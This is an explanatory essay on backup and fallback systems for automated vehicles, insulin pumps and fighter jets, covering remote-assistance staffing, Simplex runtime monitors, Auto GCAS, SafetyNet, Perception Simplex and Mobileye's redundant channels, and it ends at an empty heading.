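On an ordinary day, more than half the staff are idle. During the power cut, each car needs help only once every half hour of driving, but the workers can keep just 300 cars moving. The company would need about 33 workers to prevent a long queue. Each worker is as competent as before, so a test with one car would not reveal the problem.

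Real streets can be worse than this, because stopped cars get in each other's way. According to a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. A worker might answer one car's request and find that it still can't move, because the car in front is waiting for another worker. Staff may need to clear cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

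Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces confirmation requests, but it also removes a check. Waymo's account omits how often remote workers overruled a car, which would help show how much safety the confirmations added.

Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, so a car could not treat every dark junction as a four-way stop. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over several problems, including some at manually controlled intersections. A car that crosses decisively without understanding an officer's signals could be more dangerous than one that waits for help.

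### Other stopped fleets

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said the failure affected at least 100 vehicles. Nobody was hurt, according to the police briefing reported by Caixin Global (2026).

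One robotaxi passenger was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which the car's help line repeatedly hung up on him. He eventually got through on another number. Too many simultaneous calls or a fault in the help line could have caused the hang-ups. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that the authorities later suspended new robotaxi licences.

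Some shared failures need people on the street to fix them. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. A remote worker can tell a car which way to go but can't recharge its battery or tow it out of the water. An operator planning for such events has to count tow trucks and drivers as well as remote workers.

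### An insulin pump without glucose readings

Automated insulin delivery divides the work similarly, but the person usually has more time. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the pump's steady background dose. The user still has to tell the pump about meals.

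Tandem's t:slim X2 pump, running the company's Control-IQ software, stops making these adjustments after 20 minutes without sensor readings. It goes back to the background rate the user has programmed for that time of day, up to a limit of 3 units an hour. The automation resumes when the readings return. Until then, the user has to check glucose with a fingertip blood test and decide whether to take more insulin, eat some sugar or change the rate.

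The preset rate is a thin backup because it continues the treatment without responding to its effects. Suppose the programmed rate is 1 unit an hour, but after hard exercise the user needs only half that. Over four hours, the pump delivers two units too many. If each unit lowers the user's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, the excess could eventually lower it by 100, enough to turn a normal level into a dangerous one.

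This is a milder case than flight 447 for several reasons. People managed diabetes with preset pump rates long before software could adjust them, so the backup is a workable treatment on its own. Users often have hours to respond, although low blood sugar can develop faster after exercise or a large dose. They also get regular practice by making decisions about insulin every day. And a failed sensor normally affects one person, who does not compete with a thousand others for attention.

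The user loses some information along with the automation, as the pilots did. The sensor that guides the pump also triggers its low-glucose alarm, so a sensor failure disables both the automation and the alarm. An alert about the missing readings helps only if the user notices it, which is least certain during sleep. The fingertip test gives the user a measurement that does not depend on the failed sensor.

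### What people can be relied on to do

The best argument for a human fallback is that people can handle situations nobody listed in advance. A remote worker can recognise a police officer's gesture or work out that a street is closed for a parade. A person with diabetes knows they have just been running. Conventional programs lack this breadth, and a second learned driver may share the first one's gaps. A person may therefore be the only practical option for some of the failures that a thin backup doesn't cover.

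That breadth is useful only if the person is paying attention. BEA notes that crews in cruise generally monitor the automation with confidence, because it performs so well, and concentrate on navigation and fuel. It considers the copilots' initial surprise a normal reaction for any crew. A remote worker who joins after a car has stopped has an easier task, since the car can usually wait while the worker studies the scene, but the same worker could not take over a car about to hit something.

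People get less practice at handling failures as the primary becomes more reliable. If it fails once every 10,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will encounter a failure about once every 12 years. If it were ten times as reliable, most pilots would never encounter one in their careers. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, but BEA found that trainees more or less knew which failures to expect, so the sessions did not prepare them for the shock of a real one.

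Staffing is easier to calculate than attention or skill, but a company that hires for an ordinary day will have too few people when one cause affects the whole fleet. It could share workers between cities, which would help with a local power cut but not with a software fault that stops every car. It could also park some cars as soon as requests rise. In the example, ten workers can support about 300 cars through a power cut, so a regulator could require the company to reduce its active fleet to that number or show that it can quickly bring in more staff.

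## How control passes to the backup

When a failure is fast, a monitor has to switch to the backup automatically, often before anything has visibly gone wrong, because neither a remote worker nor a startled pilot can reliably make that decision within half a second. The monitor must act early enough for the backup to help, but without interrupting a primary system that is working well.

### The Simplex architecture

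Many designs for an automatic takeover descend from Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex pairs a complex primary controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple, usually thin backup that engineers can verify. A monitor tracks the state of the system, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the steering and brakes.

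The same steps repeat many times a second. The primary proposes a command, such as a steering angle and a speed. The monitor calculates where that command would take the system by the next check and whether the backup could still keep it safe from there. If so, the switch lets the command through; otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

In a car, a Simplex monitor leaves the primary in control as long as the backup could still stop safely, even if the car is wandering oddly within its lane. The monitor therefore doesn't have to determine whether the primary is right.

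The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Simplex assumes that engineers can work out this region at design time, as Törngren, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2018). That is easier for a machine in a closed workshop than for a car, whose recoverable region changes whenever another vehicle moves.

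*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the region, *R*, as a set of states in which the backup always has a safe action that leads to another state in *R*. If the system starts in *R* and the switch never lets the primary take it outside, the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, because each safe action leaves another one available.

*R* is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, is still undamaged, but no backup can prevent the crash. The switch has to act at the last check before the car would leave *R*, which may be several seconds before a collision.

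### Braking or steering

How early the switch must act depends on what the backup can do. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup starts to affect the car half a second after the monitor decides to switch. The car covers 10 metres in that time. If the backup can only brake, and does so at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs another 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore decide to switch at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

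Suppose the backup can also steer, and moving 2 metres to the side would clear the obstacle. At a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, this takes √(2 × 2 ÷ 4) = 1 second, in which the car travels 20 metres forward. The car also travels 10 metres during the delay, so the backup needs about 30 metres in total.

The second figure is optimistic because it leaves out the time the steering force takes to build up and assumes that the space beside the car is free. The car would also still be moving sideways at 4 metres per second as it passed the obstacle, so the backup would need more room to straighten it.

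| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to steer aside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 45 m |

After the delay, the distance needed to brake grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to steer aside grows only in proportion to the speed. In this example, being able to steer aside saves no distance at 10 metres per second and 60 metres at 30 metres per second.

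Suppose the primary has detected an obstacle and plans to start steering around it from 40 metres away. At 50 metres the primary is working correctly, but a brake-only backup has to take over because it will soon be too late to brake to a stop before the obstacle. If the backup can steer, the monitor can wait another second, and by then the primary has begun its manoeuvre. A more capable backup therefore causes fewer needless takeovers, a benefit that capability coverage does not measure.

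The monitor can wait only if it detects that the neighbouring lane is free. If a truck is there, the recoverable region shrinks to the states from which braking alone can recover, and the switch must act at 50 metres. The steering backup therefore needs a monitor that also covers the neighbouring lane.

A company with a brake-only backup can instead make the primary more cautious, so that it starts to slow down or change lanes well before the 50-metre point. Törngren and colleagues recommend designing the two channels together, so that the backup takes over only when necessary. The drawback is that the primary then has to drive within limits that the backup sets, even when it could safely do more.

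### False and missed takeovers

In a false takeover, the switch gives control to the backup even though the primary would have stayed safe. In a missed takeover, the backup does not get control in time.

Törngren and colleagues express the balance between false takeovers and missed failures as a threshold on risk. The monitor estimates the risk of harm over the next few seconds, and the situation counts as hazardous if the estimate reaches a set maximum. Lowering the maximum catches more real failures but also causes more false takeovers.

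At ten checks a second, the monitor makes 36,000 an hour. To keep false takeovers to one in 100 hours, it can give a false alarm in only one of every 3.6 million checks. An ordinary obstacle detector is likely to give false alarms far more often than that on single sensor readings.

One remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If each check has one chance in 1,000 of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion. In practice the errors are not independent, because a misleading reflection may last for many checks. Waiting for the two extra checks also adds 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 20 metres per second, so the monitor has to start checking for danger at 54 metres instead of 50.

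### What the monitor looks at

A learned system often gives no sign that its answer is wrong, so the backup cannot rely only on the primary to report its own faults, even though that is the easiest way to detect them. The backup channel that Törngren and colleagues propose therefore uses both internal and external evidence. Internally, it reads the primary's error reports and compares the path the primary planned with the path the car is taking. Externally, it checks for dangerous situations, such as driving too close to the vehicle in front. If the situation is dangerous and the primary has not begun its own safety manoeuvre, the backup channel treats this as an error the primary has not detected and takes over.

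The design also covers a failure of the backup channel. The backup can send the primary a regular signal that it is working. If the signal stops, the primary brings the car to a minimal risk condition, because it would otherwise be driving without a backup.

An external monitor can check the AI's inputs, its outputs, or both. Fenn and colleagues point out that an input check works only if engineers understand which inputs lead to bad outputs. An output check avoids that problem but requires a definition of a safe output. That definition is hard to apply without the inputs, since a sharp left turn may be correct at one moment and fatal at the next. If the AI runs faster than the monitor, the monitor may also compare an output with what was expected at a different moment.

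*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several checks in one car. Several different AI models interpret the surroundings, and a "function monitor" excludes any model whose output differs too much from the others. An "anomaly monitor" looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a non-AI perception program, which groups nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then keep driving with less detailed perception, with an emergency stop as a last resort.

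### Handing control back

Once the backup has control, it can keep control until the vehicle stops, or the switch can return control to the primary. Returning control spares passengers a needless stop after a false alarm, but a poorly designed rule for returning it can make the two systems alternate rapidly.

In the braking example, suppose the switch uses the same boundary in both directions. The backup takes over when the gap to the obstacle shrinks to the distance the car needs to stop, assuming the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the primary regains control as soon as the gap exceeds that distance. If the brakes respond in 0.1 seconds instead, the car starts braking 48 metres from the obstacle. After 0.8 seconds of braking, it has slowed to 16 metres per second, and the gap and the required distance are both 33.6 metres. With any further braking, the gap exceeds the required distance,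 and the switch returns control to the primary. If the primary still hasn't detected the obstacle, it speeds up and the backup has to take over again almost immediately.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. If the switch required 10 spare metres before returning control, the car in the example would stop before the primary regained it. The switch could also keep the backup in control for a minimum time, or until there is evidence that the primary has detected the obstacle.

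Törngren and colleagues mention returning control only as a possible extension of their design. In the system of Aslam and colleagues, a remote operator can take responsibility for a problem the car can't resolve, and the car takes it back only after the operator confirms that the problem is over. A backup that always stops the car and waits for such confirmation is the easiest to reason about, but every false takeover then stops the car and uses some of a remote operator's time.

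### Runtime assurance in aviation

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance. ASTM International's standard practice F3269, revised in 2021, covers runtime assurance for aircraft. It applies to functions too complex to approve by the usual methods. It allows one or more backups, called recovery functions, and requires the monitor's input data to be trustworthy.

In the pattern Fenn and colleagues describe, the monitor may check for invalid inputs, abnormal outputs or signs that the program is running incorrectly, and any of these can trigger a recovery function. There may be several recovery functions, since an aircraft approaching a hillside needs a different response from one that has lost its radio link. Choosing among many of them under uncertainty can become a complex decision, and Fenn and colleagues warn that it may be as hard to assure as the original function.

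Designers also have to decide where the complex function begins. An AI system usually has ordinary software that cleans up sensor data before the neural network receives it. If the monitor uses the same cleaned data, a bug in that software could corrupt the input to both. Engineers must either build that software as carefully as the monitor or send raw data to the monitor through a separate path.

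For the most critical uses, the developer has to show that the monitor detects every dangerous failure of the AI in all operating conditions, and that no failure of the AI can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think separating the monitor from the AI could meet the second requirement, but they consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the first for a learned function. However, they find compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation generally.

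### Pulling up at the last moment

One example in service is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. The primary controller is a human pilot, who may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, ground collisions account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

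The system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground. If so, at the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times normal gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override it. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system had already begun the recovery when the student came round and helped to pull up.

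Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the difference may be one recent save. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that the recovery works in service, but they do not establish the 98 percent figure, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

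*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the developers gave avoiding needless activations a higher priority than saving the aircraft. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so an unexpected climb could spoil a mission or expose the aircraft to enemy fire, and pilots who experienced many of them would probably turn the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of needless activations, and also on whether the automatic manoeuvre resembled what they would have done themselves.

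A stronger backup manoeuvre lets the monitor wait longer, as with steering in the car, so a hard pull-up helps keep such activations rare. A jet diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height, once its wings are level, in a pull-up at five times gravity, but about 430 metres at three times gravity. The gentler recovery would have to begin about 220 metres higher, where many pilots would still be in full control.

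There are limits to how strong the recovery can be. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 paper, describes a "do no harm" principle under which the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the airframe or make the aircraft uncontrollable.

Engineers reached the present balance between protection and nuisance activations through extensive flight testing. A 2010 project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that later adjustments to the predicted flight paths and height margins widened the protection and made nuisance activations less likely. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a test flight low over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for unwarranted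 climbs.

The monitor in Auto GCAS has a much easier job than one in a car, because mountains don't move and are already on its map. It does not have to recognise anything, and the developers built a separate system to avoid other aircraft. Auto GCAS's record is good evidence for the Simplex arrangement but provides little evidence about monitoring an AI that has to interpret a busy street.

### SafetyNet

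*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reported an early test of a learned driver with a rule-based fallback. The team at Toyota's Woven Planet subsidiary trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving to plan a car's path. A program then checked whether each plan was physically possible for the car, obeyed the traffic rules, and kept the car far enough from everything around it.

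If the network's plan failed the checks, the fallback generated simple alternatives along the lane, including keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance and making an emergency stop. It discarded those that failed the same checks and chose the one most similar to the network's plan, which makes the change of control less abrupt.

The researchers compared the network with and without the fallback in a simulation based on recorded drives.

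| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Driving counted as passive when the car fell behind the human driver's recorded position and was going at least 5 metres per second slower. Vitelli and colleagues consider the increase in passive driving a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. Uncomfortable braking decreased, probably because the fallback rejected many of the network's jerkier plans.

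The fallback reduced collisions by 95 percent, but the network alone had one about every 11 miles, so there were many crude mistakes to catch. The network often cut corners too closely or treated a bus as if it were the size of a car. With the fallback, there was still a collision about every 217 miles, although the count included passing within 5 centimetres of something. A better network would make fewer easy mistakes, and the fallback might prevent a smaller share of the remaining collisions.

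The team also drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers. The fallback had control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. At that rate, it is a regular part of the driving system, and its passive style affects every trip.

In one simulated failure, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback then had no path that left a comfortable distance between the two vehicles. Its checks had let the car get into a position from which it could not recover well, which is the error a Simplex monitor should prevent.

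The fallback relied on the same list of surrounding objects as the network, so if the perception system had missed a pedestrian, a plan to drive through the pedestrian's position would have passed every check.

### Perception Simplex

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, designed a backup for that kind of mistake. They examined official investigations of four fatal crashes involving automated control. In each case the system had failed to detect or had disregarded an obstacle in the car's path: a truck in two of the crashes, a crash barrier in another and a pedestrian in the fourth.

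Perception Simplex adds a safety layer to an ordinary self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0. The layer uses a conventional algorithm to separate lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles by looking for sudden changes in slope. It then compares the obstacles it finds with those the AI detected. The AI keeps control unless it has missed an obstacle the car could hit before stopping, in which case the safety layer applies the brakes.

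The researchers could analyse this algorithm mathematically because it follows fixed geometric rules. They derived a minimum height, rising with distance, above which it always detects an obstacle under stated conditions. For an obstacle of a given height, this gives a distance *D* within which detection is certain, after subtracting a small safety margin. A car with a computing delay *L* and braking deceleration *a* can stop within *D* if

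*vL* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*) ≤ *D*

The highest safe speed is therefore *v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres an hour. This corresponds to a *D* of about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The gaps between its beams widen with distance, so a more distant low obstacle may fall between them.

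In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, the vehicle was deleted from the AI's output. Below the speed limit, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the start, so the safety layer did as well as any brake-only backup could. Above the limit, it did worse, as expected from the theory.

The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds was slightly too short. In the slowest cases, the safety layer's two computing steps took 0.038 and 0.010 seconds. Using their sum lowers the safe speed only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second, but a guarantee has to hold in the slowest case. Weather has a larger effect. The researchers estimate that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth, and with a range of 10 metres the safe speed would be about 12 metres per second.

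The researchers also tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo's cars in 16 clear-weather scenes. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found errors in the labels for 153. The remaining ten were all sightings of one vehicle, which the algorithm had split into pieces. They concluded that the algorithm had missed no obstacles. The result is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 were probably repeated views of the same objects, so they are not thousands of independent tests.

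The safety layer returns control to the AI when the AI detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two. This keeps the backup simple but leaves no protection if the AI detects the deer and responds badly. The guarantee covers only missed obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

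### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can stop a car for an obstacle the car would not have hit, because its safety layer does not use lane markings. For example, another car parked just outside the lane may trigger the brakes. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, is designed to reduce these false takeovers by passing information both ways between the AI and the safety layer.

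When the AI proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer blocks it and requests another plan. With the request, it sends the constraint that the AI violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle. If the new plan passes the check, the AI keeps control. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes the car.

The safety layer uses the AI's estimate of where the lanes are to decide how to respond to an obstacle the AI has missed. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is further away.

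Safety engineers normally do not allow a trusted component to rely on an untrusted one. The researchers argue that such reliance is acceptable if the borrowed function and the protected function do not depend on each other. Lane detection meets this condition if it does not feed into obstacle detection or use its results. They prohibit the safety layer from using anything the AI's obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both.

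In the main experiment, an obstacle sat near the car's lane and the AI was made to fail to detect it. Each system drove the route ten times in simulation.

| System | Collisions | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane data | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the AI running alone hit it every time. Both Simplex systems stopped every time, but neither completed a route. The researchers tested the request for a new plan separately, using different driving software that could accept constraints. That car completed 29 of 39 runs (74 percent) because it sometimes changed lanes before it needed to brake. They have not yet shown both links working in one car.

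The increase from 1 to 7 completed routes is large for such a small change, but it comes from one scenario without other traffic. The design also assumes that obstacles are stationary, sensors work and lane detection is correct. If the lane estimate is wrong, the safety layer might respond to an obstacle directly ahead by only releasing the accelerator, where Perception Simplex would have braked.

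The paper's probability model can show the size of this effect. Suppose the AI gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, each error leads to an unsafe action half the time if nothing stops it, and the lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The car then acts unsafely in 75 percent of cases with the AI alone, 50 percent with Perception Simplex and 62.5 percent with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues reply, correctly, that neither design guaranteed safety when lane detection fails, but a company choosing between them still has to find out how often the two errors occur together. In their test, a single neural network produced both estimates, so the errors could coincide more often than they would by chance.

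### Can a simple monitor check a complex AI?

To judge whether an AI has understood a street, a monitor may have to understand the street equally well. Fenn and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because engineers need trustworthy perception to check perception. They note that many programs for detecting unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. Inputs that look familiar but still cause a mistake are even harder to specify, because nobody knew about them beforehand. If the monitor has to be a second neural network, the engineers have two components they can't verify.

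Perception Simplex avoids much of this problem by detecting obstacles without identifying them. Bansal and colleagues show that a car can avoid collisions if it has the combined area that all obstacles occupy. The monitor therefore does not need to tell a pedestrian from a post, which is the part of perception that most needs machine learning. The algorithm can also process a lidar scan in 40 milliseconds on one core of an embedded processor.

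The monitor checks only whether the AI has missed an obstacle, so it does not catch many other failures. It will not react if the AI misreads a red light or a police officer's signal. It can stop a car in front of a barrier, but it cannot detect that a lane is closed if the lane looks open. It may also brake for smoke or dust, which can return lidar pulses much as a solid object does.

Another reply, called model-centred assurance, is based on the primary's better sensors and greater computing power. Fenn and colleagues report that its proponents argue that a monitor with inferior sensors will be less capable than the system it checks, so it should use the primary's inputs to build its own model of the surroundings. The monitor would then have better information, but a dirty camera could give both systems bad data, and a model detailed enough to check the AI may be as hard to verify as the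 AI itself.

A company can also make the monitor's task easier by restricting where the vehicle operates. Törngren and colleagues expect safety limits to be easier to define in a well-controlled domain, where many dangerous situations are unlikely or impossible. Auto GCAS has a similar advantage because the terrain it monitors is fixed and mapped.

The objection is therefore strongest against a monitor that has to confirm everything the AI perceives, and weaker against one that only has to decide whether the backup must act now. A thin backup makes that decision simpler. If the backup can only brake, the monitor mainly needs to measure how far ahead the road is clear. With a full backup, the primary may propose to cross a junction while the backup proposes to wait, and the monitor has to determine which system has interpreted the scene correctly. Törngren and colleagues give this unresolved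 disagreement as one reason duplicating the main driving system does not solve the safety problem.

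## Whether two capable systems fail independently

There is a strong mathematical argument for building two full driving systems, even though a monitor may be unable to tell which of them has interpreted a junction correctly. As with the duplicated computers described earlier, if each system fails with probability ε in a given hour and their failures are independent, both fail in that hour with probability ε². Neither system has to be exceptionally reliable, provided they fail at different times.

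*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) applies this argument to sensing. It estimates that human drivers have one injury accident in about 50,000 hours, and considers a target of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures for an automated car. Two independent sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the target. The paper calls such a car 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although its own figures give 2,000.

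The calculation treats two failures in the same hour as a joint failure, which is pessimistic for brief errors. If each system makes one error every 10,000 hours and the error lasts a second, two independent systems would be wrong at the same moment only about once in 180 billion hours. This reasoning doesn't apply to a broken sensor, which stays broken until someone replaces it. Situations are often simpler to count than hours, so ε can also mean the chance of failing in a situation that calls for action, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

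### The saving in testing

Independence would also make the systems much easier to test. If failures occur at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 percent when λ*T* is about 3. So if a fleet drives about 3/λ hours without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below λ.

| What engineers test | Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
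|---|---|---|
| The pair, as one system | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| Each system alone | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to complete the larger test, while ten cars could complete the smaller one in about four months. Engineers would need about 37,000 hours for each system to have 95 percent confidence in both results at once, but this hardly changes the comparison. They may also have to repeat the test after a major software update, so the smaller test could save time repeatedly.

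*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that a company would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car using camera-based perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent perception systems would reduce the number of images to about 52 million, and three to about 1.5 million.

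### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has based a self-driving car on this argument. Most developers feed cameras, radar and lidar into a single model of the car's surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors combined this way complement each other but don't back each other up. The company built one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings, and Mobileye tested each in a separate fleet, without the other's sensors.

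Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* bases the design on a target of at least 50 million hours between failures, a thousandfold improvement over human drivers. If cars were only ten times better than human drivers, the operator of a large fleet would still face an accident every day.

Showing directly that a system fails no more than once in 50 million hours would take 150 million failure-free hours. If its two channels failed independently, each would have to fail no more than once in about 7,100 hours, the square root of 50 million, and showing that would take about 21,000 hours. These figures match the saving in Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The saving therefore follows from the assumption of independence and is not evidence for it.

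There are good physical reasons to expect the channels to fail differently. Radar works in rain and darkness that can blind a camera, while a camera can recognise a metal object that produces a confusing radar echo. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera is more likely to miss an object, while lidar is more likely to report one that isn't there.

Mobileye still checks both channels against the same Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, a set of formulas for things like following distance. If those formulas assume that the car ahead brakes less sharply than it can, both channels will follow too closely. Mobileye counts perception failures separately from failures of driving policy, which decides what the car should do, so a very low rate of perception failures does not account for this kind of mistake.

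The radar-lidar channel may also be thinner than the word "complete" suggests. Radar and lidar measure reflections of their own signals, so they can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. Unless the channel gets that information from another source, the car has two ways to detect a truck but only one to read a traffic light.

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison is fair for software bugs, but it doesn't cover failures with a shared external cause, such as a tunnel where both phones would lose their signal.

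### Why train the channels separately?

In their presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, argue that a single neural network with access to every sensor may never learn to use all of its information, although that information would seem to be the best available.

One example has three sensors, each wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. Two are easy to learn from because they report the answer directly. The third represents a camera and encodes its answer in a product of three inputs, which is harder to learn. If engineers train a system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error is of the order of ε².

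A single network quickly learns to follow the two easy sensors, which agree almost all the time. They disagree in about 2ε of the examples, and the network guesses in those, so it is wrong in about ε of all examples. The hard sensor could settle these cases, but they are so rare that the network takes about 1/ε times as long to learn as it would from that sensor alone. If ε is 1 in 1,000, training takes about 1,000 times as long.

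This is a plausible reason to train the channels separately, but the example assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. It shows how a network could waste that independence, but not whether the errors of real cameras, radar and lidar are independent.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Two channels can reduce missed obstacles or false alarms, but not both. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses one only when both channels do, which happens with probability ε². But either channel can cause needless braking, so the chance of a false alarm rises to about 2ε. With three channels and a majority vote, either kind of error occurs only when at least two channels are wrong.

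Voting works for deciding whether to brake, but not when three systems draw three slightly different lanes, because there may be no majority. For these cases Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a rule they call Primary-Guardian-Fallback, or PGF. The Primary proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane or a path for the car. The car uses this proposal if the Guardian judges it valid, and otherwise uses the Fallback's answer. According to Mobileye, the Fallback is another self-driving system that can plan its own path, so this is full redundancy.

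Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each of the three components fails independently with probability at most ε, the whole system's error is of order ε². The proof has four cases. The Guardian is wrong if it accepts a bad proposal or rejects a good one.

| Primary | Guardian | The car uses | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Primary | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Fallback | ε(1 − ε) × ε |
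| Wrong | Right | Fallback | ε(1 − ε) × ε |
| Wrong | Wrong | Primary | ε² |

The last column adds up to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is also the error rate of a majority vote among three independent channels. This is slightly less than 3ε², so if ε is 10⁻⁴, the car is wrong about three times in 100 million.

The theorem requires more of the Guardian than a low error probability. A Guardian that approves every proposal is wrong only when the Primary is wrong, so its error probability is also ε, and it would score as well as the other two systems on a test that counted errors. But the car would fail exactly as often as it would with the Primary alone. The independence requirement excludes this Guardian because its errors coincide perfectly with the Primary's. Engineers therefore have to test a Guardian on bad proposals, which are rare unless created deliberately.

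Mobileye also limits PGF to rare errors that engineers cannot predict or easily reproduce, such as "AI bugs", according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. It uses other methods for errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track. The distinction makes sense because averaging over all driving would hide a system's failure to detect a certain object every time it appears. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, likewise argue that a developer must eliminate unreasonable risks as well as achieve a long average time between failures.

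### A Fallback with gaps

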